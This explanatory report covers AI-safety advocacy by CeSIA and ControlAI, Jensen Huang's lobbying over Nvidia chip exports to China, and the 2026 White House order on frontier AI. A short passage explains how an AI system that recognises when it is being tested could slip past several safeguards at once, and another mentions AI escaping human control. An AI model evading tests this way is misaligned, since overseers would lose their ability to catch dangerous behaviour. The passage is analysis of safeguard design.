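The "bazooka" is an adviser who delivers an urgent message regardless of what the official needs. Segerie worked this way when he started. He thinks it can be acceptable in a parliament, where an adviser who annoys one member can try hundreds of others. In a government, perhaps three or four people matter, and they all know one another, so one bad meeting can end the adviser's access to all of them.

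The "useful assistant" finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, even if the work has little to do with the adviser's main concern. The help might be a short note or an introduction to someone useful. Often the adviser tells the official that a measure is safe to support because another government document already describes it in the same terms.

Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. The useful assistant has by then become a "trusted adviser" who can speak more freely and expect the official to listen. Segerie adds that the adviser must explain the risks at some point or become a sycophant.

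ControlAI's meetings don't fit the bazooka description very well, and Segerie himself calls his categories caricatures. García Martínez recalls a busy day when an MP offered to queue for coffee. She declined, to save time, but her colleague accepted and later explained that people who rush through their talking points look as if they are selling something. The main difference between the two groups is that ControlAI asks for a public commitment, usually soon after the first meeting, while CeSIA may wait months to raise what it cares about most.

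He says CeSIA contributed to two specific changes in official documents. The first was to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a questionnaire that the G7 group of rich democracies started and the OECD runs. AI companies answer it publicly. CeSIA helped add questions about protecting whistleblowers and about the level at which a severe risk would become unreasonable.

The second is to a report by a UNESCO working group on "red lines", things that AI should never do or that people should never do with it. The draft covered unacceptable uses of AI but barely addressed unacceptable behaviour by AI systems, such as escaping human control. CeSIA objected and drafted a section on behaviour, which the group included.

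These claims are precise enough for someone with access to the drafts to check, and more convincing than a general claim to have informed a government. But they come from CeSIA's co-founder, and someone else in the working group might have noticed the same gap. The results are also modest, because a questionnaire can embarrass a company that has no good answer but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

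CeSIA also works in public. It started an open call for red lines on AI. It also spent less than a day arranging for a popular French news presenter to interview Yoshua Bengio, and the interview got more than 600,000 views on YouTube. Segerie thinks the interview was probably CeSIA's most efficient piece of public work in late 2025.

### Westminster and the French presidency

Segerie argues that the right choice depends partly on a country's constitution. British prime ministers depend on a majority in the House of Commons. Most ministers are MPs, so a backbencher who learns about AI today may be a minister in a few years. Backbenchers can also pressure ministers by asking questions, proposing amendments and threatening to rebel.

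The French elect their president directly, and the president appoints the prime minister, who need not be a member of parliament. Most AI legislation comes from the European Union, leaving French officials to decide how to apply it and what position France takes abroad. According to Segerie, the president's office sets the broad direction. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what France's AI safety institute does and what France proposes at the G7. He would rather brief the two or three advisers who handle these decisions than hundreds of legislators. If CeSIA had three times as many staff, he would have a third of them work on parliament.

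This explains why the two groups work differently, but it doesn't show that ControlAI chose a good approach in Britain. The largest British result so far, the AI Security Institute, came from a prime minister and a few people around him. Ministers also largely control Parliament's timetable, which is why 70 supporters could not get Sobel's bill passed.

Segerie says he has no experience of the United States, but he cites Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, as a single legislator who achieved a great deal. A campaigner there might do better to find one committed legislator than to brief every legislator or court a governor's staff.

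Both groups are also limited in what they can achieve through French or British politics, because most frontier developers are American. Segerie says that if the US government refuses to cooperate until 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. A British ban would have a similar problem, so ControlAI has also taken a draft bill to congressional offices.

### Candour and access

Insiders say officials need to trust an adviser before they will listen to an alarming message. An adviser who begins by warning of human extinction may never get a second meeting, and may make officials less willing to see other people who worry about AI. Insiders therefore begin with what officials already accept.

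García Martínez's experience is some evidence against this. Parliamentary staff predicted that the word "extinction" would put everyone off, and they were wrong about more than 100 lawmakers. She adds that an adviser who softens the message for one listener will lose that person's trust when they hear a stronger version elsewhere. But she only saw the reactions of people who had agreed to meet her. A backbencher also risks much less by signing a statement than a minister would by acting on it.

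ControlAI has had little access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Its bluntness may have limited its access, but it also chose to concentrate on backbenchers. It did meet with the prime minister's office, so talking about extinction did not rule out all access to the executive.

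Candour and publicity differ, although people often argue about them together. An adviser can be candid in private, telling a minister that AI might kill everyone, and a public campaign can hide what its organisers want. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 online dialogue between Oliver Habryka and Olivia Jimenez, was mostly about candour. They discussed people in AI policy who kept quiet about their fear of extinction or their ties to effective altruism. The case for openness is that officials who later discover what an adviser concealed have reason to doubt everything else the adviser told them.

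This is a good argument against concealment, but it doesn't require an adviser to raise extinction in the first meeting. Segerie's useful assistant can be honest if they answer direct questions truthfully and don't pretend to have no larger concern. But they may never find the right moment to raise that concern, because each new meeting gives them more to lose. A careful message can also convey very little. Bohr's letter to Churchill left out the Soviet Union altogether.

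A commenter who works on AI policy in France made a related objection to Segerie's account. Outsiders can't see or criticise an adviser's poor work when it is done in private, so the adviser may never improve. If only three or four officials matter, that adviser could also make them less willing to listen to other advisers, who wouldn't know why. The commenter still wanted private work to continue, but wanted advisers to explain openly what they think and why.

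Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American organisation, argued for public campaigning in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023). She thought people worried about AI had neglected it, partly because advocacy was unfamiliar and uncomfortable to them. She expected public pressure to complement the work of insiders.

Segerie now accepts part of this view and has withdrawn a claim, made in an earlier draft, that the public had no power. He points out that child safety dominates AI policy in several countries because voters care about it, even though experts don't rank it first. He also uses public opinion in his private work. A poll commissioned by CeSIA found that nine times as many French people supported red lines for AI as opposed them, so he can tell a minister's adviser that supporting red lines is politically safe.

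### Whether small results are worth having

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has a more serious objection to the insider approach. One of Segerie's main measures of success is how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour argues that officials adopt wording they already find acceptable, so frequent adoption may show that officials have influenced the adviser. An adviser could also get more recommendations adopted by asking for less. Segerie lists this criticism among the limits of his approach.

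Segerie replies that campaigners often neglect modest measures that could pass, such as compulsory incident reporting, because they are aiming for a moratorium that won't pass. The British government's October amendment partly supports both sides. It was the kind of modest measure Segerie has in mind, but ministers proposed it only after MPs and peers had spent weeks demanding something much stronger.

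The value of a modest measure depends on whether an AI system could get past several safeguards in the same way, which people disagree about. Many insiders want several imperfect safeguards, such as testing, audits and incident reporting, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each fail to stop a dangerous system one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. But if one ability, such as recognising when it is being tested, lets the system get past all of them, they may fail together almost one time in ten, and the second and third safeguards would add very little.

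Miotti believes that only a worldwide ban would reduce the danger of extinction, and that even slowing AI down would not. On this view, CeSIA's added questions are nearly worthless. Segerie replies that legal, political and technical safeguards tend to fail for different reasons, and that a safeguard that catches an AI system misbehaving would also give politicians a reason to do more. He concedes that the technical safeguards may fail together, and that the legal and political ones partly depend on them.

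### How long access lasts

Segerie accepts that relationships with officials are fragile and can disappear on election day, but they can also end before an election. When Burnham abolished the science department, another department had to take over its cyber security bill, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* points out. An adviser who had spent a year getting to know the old department's staff might have had to start again, although several of Sunak's AI advisers returned under Labour.

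Legislators can also change their positions. According to lgonza, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. He once described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI, but a year later he said he would need to know the specific harm before legislating, according to extracts from a Politico article in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The article also describes months of conversations between IBM, its allies and Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI Task Force with Lieu. Whether or not lobbying changed Lieu's mind, signing the statement did not commit him to supporting a law.

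Elections also remove legislators. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the British campaigns in lgonza's comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, when the Conservatives lost power. ControlAI is better protected because its supporters come from several parties and about half of those at Westminster sit in the unelected House of Lords.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

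ControlAI could test its method much as Hjort and colleagues tested briefings for Brazilian mayors. There are 650 MPs, far more than its staff can brief in a year, so the staff could choose at random whom to approach first and later compare those MPs' speeches, questions and votes with those of the MPs still waiting. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because briefed MPs would talk to the others.

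A second experiment could test candour directly. ControlAI could open half of its first meetings with a warning about extinction and half with a milder one about national security, then count how many lawmakers in each group agreed to meet again and how many took action afterwards. If the blunt opening did as well on both counts, insiders would have less reason to soften their own warnings, at least with legislators.

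CeSIA can't run experiments on three or four officials, but it could keep dated drafts of the documents it tries to change and record beforehand what it expects each to contain if it doesn't get involved. An independent person could hold these records and publish them once they were no longer sensitive.

To answer Alfour, CeSIA would also have to show that some of the wording it added was new to officials. The UNESCO section is a doubtful example, because by early 2025 an international scientific report on AI safety had discussed the loss of control over AI, and Britain's technology secretary had said publicly that it would be catastrophic. CeSIA seems to have brought an idea that governments already took seriously into a document that lacked it, which is useful but is not what Alfour asked for.

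France will elect a new president in spring 2027. If the next president's advisers consult CeSIA too, that will show that its access rests on its reputation and not just on friendships with their predecessors. A vote on an emergency shutdown power that the government opposes would be a harder test for ControlAI than any signature, because Labour MPs would have to defy their own party to vote for it.

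## Jensen Huang and US chip exports to China, 2025–2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, talks to the US president, while ControlAI and CeSIA work hard to get a meeting with a backbencher or a minister's adviser. In 2025 Donald Trump's administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again three months later, and then approved sales of a much more powerful one. Huang had lobbied for both approvals. But most of the more powerful chips that Nvidia made for Chinese buyers never reached them, because the Chinese government held them up.

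### From the H20 to the H200

Since 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China, fearing that the chips would strengthen China's military. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. By early 2025 officials were preparing to restrict the H20 too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had some H20s, had just released a chatbot that alarmed US policymakers.

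On 4 April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. The White House then put the H20 restrictions on hold, according to two unnamed sources in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). One source said this came after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. The office that writes export controls was also short of staff, which had already delayed the rule.

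The reprieve lasted only days. Later in April the administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which Nvidia estimated would cost it $5.5 billion (Kurtenbach 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*).

Huang spent the next three months trying to reverse the decision. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted White House officials who favoured trade, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, a summary of a New York Times article. In July he argued his case in the Oval Office. Within days, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. In August the White House made the Chinese sales conditional on the government taking 15 percent of the revenue.

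Huang wanted to sell better chips than the H20. On 3 December he discussed export controls with Trump and then met Republican senators in private. Bloomberg reported the same day that Congress would leave limits on chip exports out of the annual defence bill, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying. The next day six senators from both parties introduced a separate bill to block sales of more powerful chips for at least 30 months (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025)).

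On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, provided the US government got 25 percent. Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, stayed off limits. Under the Commerce Department's rule of January 2026, a company could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and the government would collect its 25 percent as a tariff when they entered the United States.

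### What reached China

The Commerce Department licensed ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none by mid-May 2026. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the Chinese government had advised companies against buying the H200s because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. It also reportedly feared tampering while the chips passed through the United States, as they did under the arrangement that earned Trump's government its 25 percent.

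Some chips did reach China later. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. This was about 2 percent of its revenue. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

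On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Huang had resigned five days earlier over his affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer that the Justice Department was investigating for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The scandal probably hastened the decision, but the halt cost Nvidia little because China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

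The day before Nvidia confirmed the halt, the administration had also tightened its own rules by barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year, though Nvidia expected other customers to make up the difference. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would earn from a year of Hopper chip sales to China at the autumn's rate.

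### Whether the sales help or harm the United States

Huang's main argument is that a ban protects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, from its strongest competitor. With the Chinese market to itself, Huawei could earn enough to improve its chips, set its own technical standards and then sell abroad. In December 2026 Huang compared this to the contest over 5G phone networks, which he thinks the United States lost (IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*).

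He had made a similar case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a private meeting on 1 May 2025. A senior committee aide explained it to Reuters with an example, which Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Nvidia* (2025) reproduces in Greek. If a future Chinese model were free to use and ran best on Huawei's chips, people worldwide would want those chips. If Chinese developers built their models on Nvidia's chips instead, they would remain dependent on an American supplier.

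Opponents answer that computing power is the United States' main advantage over China. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, pointed out that China already leads in electricity and engineers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that H200 exports would cut the American lead in AI computing power in 2026 from about tenfold to at most fivefold. The institute's Tim Fist expected Chinese companies to use the chips to run Chinese models that would compete with American ones abroad (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα*).

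Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts that China would stay dependent on US chips. He wrote in January 2026 that China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years and chip sales give China "a big boost during that time" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.

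Much of this disagreement depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can already sell every chip they have the capacity to make. If they can, each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power and takes no sales from Huawei. If not, Nvidia could take revenue that Huawei would have spent on catching up.

In April 2025 Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said that China could not make as many chips as it needed, which supports Huang's opponents. Huang claimed a year later that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). But when the administration restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). This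 suggests that Chinese companies did not have enough chips of their own.

Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 weakens Huang's case, because it suggests that China will avoid dependence on Nvidia even when the chips are for sale. But his opponents may have overestimated how much the sales would help China, since a government desperate for computing power would not leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

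### How Huang made his case

Trump said in July 2025 that he had once wanted to break up Nvidia, "before I learned the facts here". His aides told him that competitors would need years to catch up, and after he met Huang he understood why (Mezha's *Трамп передумав розділяти NVIDIA та дозволив продаж чипів у Китай*). Trump had few settled views about the company, so Huang had an unusually good chance to shape them. Huang stayed in touch with Trump, went with him to Beijing in May 2026, and later told Congress that they had exchanged disappearing messages.

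Huang also had help from people who saw Trump more often than he did. Mukherjee (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, reported that Huang's best-known ally was David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar. Such an ally can repeat a visitor's argument after the visitor leaves and respond to opponents. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly defended the H20 sales with reasoning much like Huang's. He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" product and said that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

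Like Segerie's useful assistant, Huang began with what the official already cared about, publicly describing Nvidia's interests in Trump's terms. At a conference in Washington in October 2025, he praised the president repeatedly and claimed that all their conversations were about manufacturing in America. When reporters asked about China, he first said he wanted America to win the AI race, and only later added that cutting off Chinese developers could "hurt us more" (Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech*).

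Huang could also offer investment. A promise to build data centres costs money, so it shows how much a company wants a decision, but not that its advice is right. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped the December 2025 meeting with Huang and discounted his advice, much as the model of biased advice predicts. Kennedy said, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*).

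In October 2025 Nvidia pledged $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom and asked to remain anonymous. Huang told House members in December 2026 that the White House had requested the money. Democrats pointed out that the H200 approval came soon after the pledge, but nobody has produced public evidence of an exchange (IBTimes UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation*). The pledge can't explain the H20 reversal, which came three months earlier.

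### Trade talks and other explanations

Trump was bargaining with China throughout this period, and chips were one thing he could offer. The administration officially linked the July reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. In December Trump said he had agreed on the H200 sales with President Xi Jinping (Khaleej Times' *China market for Nvidia AI chips to open 'over time'* (2026)).

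| Decision in 2025 | Huang's last reported contact | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| Early April: H20 restrictions on hold | Mar-a-Lago dinner, days before | Trade war |
| Later in April: H20 restrictions imposed | The same dinner | Trade war |
| July: H20 licences promised | Oval Office meeting, days before | Deal on rare-earth magnets |
| December: H200 approved | Meeting with Trump, five days before | Agreement with Xi |

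Huang had access shortly before all four decisions, including the one that went against him. The two lasting decisions in his favour came while Trump was making trade deals with China. Those deals therefore explain the timing better than Huang's meetings do.

The trade talks don't explain why Trump offered chips. He could have cut tariffs instead, and many in his own party thought that chip sales endangered national security. Huang had spent months telling him that the sales would benefit the United States. If Trump believed this, he could give Xi something without feeling that he had lost anything. So Huang may have affected what Trump was willing to trade, and the talks may have determined when he traded it.

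Huang may also have lowered the share of H200 sales that Trump demanded. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters about Huang's closed testimony. By Meeks's account, Trump first demanded 50 percent, and Huang bargained him down to 25 (The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation*). If Meeks is right, this is the most specific sign of Huang's influence, although Trump may have opened with a figure he didn't expect to get.

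Trump had reasons of his own to help Nvidia. The government stood to gain revenue from the sales, and Nvidia is large enough to move the stock market. He has acknowledged that falling share prices were part of why he wanted Huang reinstated in November 2026 (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The same concern could have inclined him to allow the sales a year earlier, whatever Huang said.

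Officials may also have reached Huang's conclusion themselves. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes months of internal debate, after which officials seem to have decided that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence. Huang had been arguing something close to this, so he could equally have persuaded them. This reasoning could also be a respectable explanation for a decision Trump had made for other reasons.

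Huang did not get everything he wanted. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips in China, but Trump never gave permission (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

### When advice becomes capture

Huang had a large financial interest in the decisions he was advising on, but that alone does not make them regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence.

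In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and foundations. They approached no one who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, the social or intellectual status of people in the industry in seven, and donations and gifts in four.

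Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy at that time. The study is also about regulating AI systems, not exporting chips, and it predates Huang's campaign. But the interviewees described companies making an argument similar to Huang's, that avoiding regulation was necessary to beat China, to officials. One interviewee thought politicians liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

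The H20 and H200 decisions probably meet the second condition, at least in part, because Huang's advice seems to have affected what Trump was willing to sell. Whether they meet the first condition depends on the unsettled argument about Huawei. Any harm from the H200 has been limited so far because China rejected most of the chips.

The way the administration reached these decisions is easier to criticise. Huang met only Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, complained that he was lobbying in secret. According to Meeks, Huang regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president. The export-control office had lost its most senior expert in February 2025, just before the H20 decisions. All this left fewer people able to check Huang's advice, though it doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

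Most theories of capture start with a company that wants something from officials, but in this case the officials also made demands. The White House asked for the ballroom donation and took a share of the sales. That share gives the government a financial reason to approve more exports, even if Nvidia's representatives make no further visits to the White House.

The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article from December 2026, argues that US policy on chip exports to China under Trump depended largely on his personal ties with a few chief executives. Bills before Congress would reduce the value of those ties. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip licences for China, much as it can block arms sales. Nvidia would then have to persuade many legislators as well as the president, and Huang's testimony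 in December angered members of both parties. The article concedes that the scandal did not invalidate his argument about Huawei.

### What only the industry knows

The best defence of Huang's access is that the government needed to hear from him. Nvidia knows how its chips perform, what Chinese customers want and how fast Huawei is improving. Officials who refused to listen would write worse rules. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially on AI, where governments lack expertise. But companies mix useful facts with self-serving ones. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former government officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed the two.

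Smuggling shows why a government can't rely entirely on a company's knowledge. Nvidia was better placed than any government office to find out where its chips went, but it would lose sales if it found that they were going to China. According to Meeks, Huang had denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips there. In December 2026 he conceded under oath that some had ended up in China, and told senators that this happened far down the supply chain, through "our customers' customers' customer". When Nvidia tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia eventually stopped selling to it.

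Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and giving independent groups more access to policymakers. Britain took a similar step for AI models by setting up an institute that could test developers' claims. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking on advanced processors, so officials would no longer have to rely on Nvidia's account of where they are.

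## The White House orders on frontier AI, May to December 2026

In May 2026 David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, got Trump to cancel an executive order hours before the signing. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, won back most of that order within two weeks. In August Jensen Huang, who had also advised Trump on chip exports, was one of three executives who reportedly talked the president out of a plan for an AI regulator. Wiles and Bessent couldn't save the plan, and by December the administration was relying mainly on voluntary promises from the companies.

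### How Mythos alarmed Trump's advisers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding unknown weaknesses in software. Hackers use them to break into computer systems, so Anthropic shared the model only with selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. Fortune (2026) reports that they warned the executives about Mythos. *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, says Bessent wanted to hear the executives' own concerns.

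Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, kept in touch with security experts whom the model had frightened. It is less clear who briefed Wiles. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times and based mostly on unnamed sources, says some White House aides learned about AI as they went along, by questioning people in the industry. A senior official told the Journal that Mythos was a "red flashing light" that led to days of round-the-clock calls.

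Anthropic stood to gain from the warning, since calling a model dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Its contract dispute with the Pentagon gave officials another reason to distrust it. But its partners could use Mythos and see what the model found, so officials did not have to take Anthropic's word. Officials could not check predictions of human extinction in the same way. Bessent was already responsible for the stability of the banking system, and he feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt it.

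Early on, Vice President JD Vance and others suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies disclose information. According to Bloomberg's sources, early versions of the executive order would have required companies to share their models before release. By May the order only invited them to do so, and the sources don't say who made that change. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the officials and outside advisers who thought regulation would hold the industry back.

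### What the draft order would have done

In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein analysed a leaked copy of the draft. Most of the draft told government agencies to protect their computers against AI-enabled attacks. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials would coordinate finding software weaknesses and distributing fixes.

The disputed part concerned new models. A developer could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability passed a threshold set through secret tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) would make the final decision. The developer could then give officials access to a covered model for up to 90 days before release, so they could find the weaknesses it exposed and have them fixed. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

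Frazier and Rozenshtein call this about as mild as a serious government response could be, but they accept that it had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't. Officials would help choose the "trusted partners" who got a model early, so they could favour some businesses over others. The federal testing centre might also have struggled to keep up. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If all six had gone through a full 90-day review, officials would have been testing about six at a time, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

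OpenAI broadly supported the draft, but others in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. One industry source told Axios that nobody knew why the Treasury should lead on software security (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The source also said companies were unsure whether they could still share a model with allied governments for testing while American officials had it.

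### The cancelled signing

Press accounts, most of them based on unnamed officials, give this sequence.

- Earlier in the week, Kratsios, Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, briefed Sacks on the draft. He indicated that he could live with it.
- On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon.
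- That night, Sacks began to object that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory.
- On Thursday morning, he called Trump. A senior White House official said Sacks did this "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included".
- About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called it off. Some executives were already on their way to Washington.

Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) based their account of the call, in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, on the official and two other people. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that reviewing models before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Sacks did not respond to a request for comment. Trump told reporters that morning that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger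 the American lead over China.

Trump's stated reason matches the argument attributed to Sacks, though Trump had often said similar things about China. The Wall Street Journal also reports that Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Wiles was well placed to know, but she and her colleagues had a reason to blame an outsider, because otherwise they would have had to admit planning a ceremony without being sure of the president's support.

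There are two other explanations for the delay. Four people told Cai and colleagues that poor attendance was part of the reason. Several chief executives couldn't come at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send less senior people. That might explain a new date for the ceremony, but not why Trump criticised the order itself. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks gave Trump an occasion to do what he already wanted.

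### Whether Musk and Zuckerberg also swayed Trump

The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also made last-minute calls that helped convince Trump not to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta both denied this. Musk wrote that the report was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards. Trump, Musk and Zuckerberg all have an interest in how people see the decision.

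Axios reported that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. This is compatible with the denials, because Trump decided during the same hours and Axios didn't say which conversations came first. The Washington Post's account contradicts them. Musk and Zuckerberg might not want voters to think they had stopped a safety measure, while officials might have preferred to blame billionaires. Without phone records, we can safely conclude only that the evidence for Sacks's influence is much stronger than for Musk's or Zuckerberg's, since these accounts agree on his call and he hasn't publicly denied it.

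### Why one call was enough

An executive order needs only the president's signature. Wiles's team had spent months negotiating the text, but that did not commit Trump to signing it. Sacks had to persuade only Trump, who already leaned his way, which in Crawford and Sobel's model makes advice easier to believe.

Sacks was also asking for very little, since Trump could postpone the order with almost no downside and still sign it later. But Wiles and Bessent wanted him to take a public step that some of his supporters in the industry opposed.

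Sacks's objection came too late for anyone to reply. If he had objected when Kratsios and the others briefed him, they could have offered him a shorter review or prepared Trump for his argument. They thought he agreed, so they had no reason to do either. Sacks may have changed his mind after hearing from companies, or he may have agreed in the briefing only to avoid an argument. Either way, the staff trusted him somewhat less after the surprise, though Trump apparently trusted him as much as before.

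Sacks had financial interests that might have affected his advice. His venture firm holds stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and ethics officials had made it sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. The Wall Street Journal reports that some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but doesn't report that they found anything. His advice was also consistent with what he had said in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a remark quoted in the law firm Jones Walker's commentary on the order.

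### How Wiles and Bessent revived the order

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives two officials' account of how the order was revived. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models were only getting more powerful, so it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the following weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review, and he approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order in private the same day.

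This time Sacks was part of the meeting, so Trump heard his objections and the answers to them before deciding. Trump then signed within a day, without a ceremony, which left opponents little time to try again. A chief of staff can arrange all of this because she helps decide whom the president meets and when. An outside adviser can call the president but can't easily set up a meeting or make sure a decision gets carried out.

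Katherine Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described the signed text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences, in the length of the review and the role of the commerce secretary.

| Term | Draft, 21 May | Signed order, 2 June |
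|---|---|---|
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Final say on which models are covered | NSA | NSA |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
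| Software security clearinghouse | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) says the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Many news reports said they came before release to the public. Just Security points out that these partners could then have the model to themselves indefinitely. The public might therefore wait much longer than 30 days, and a business outside the chosen group could be at a disadvantage throughout.

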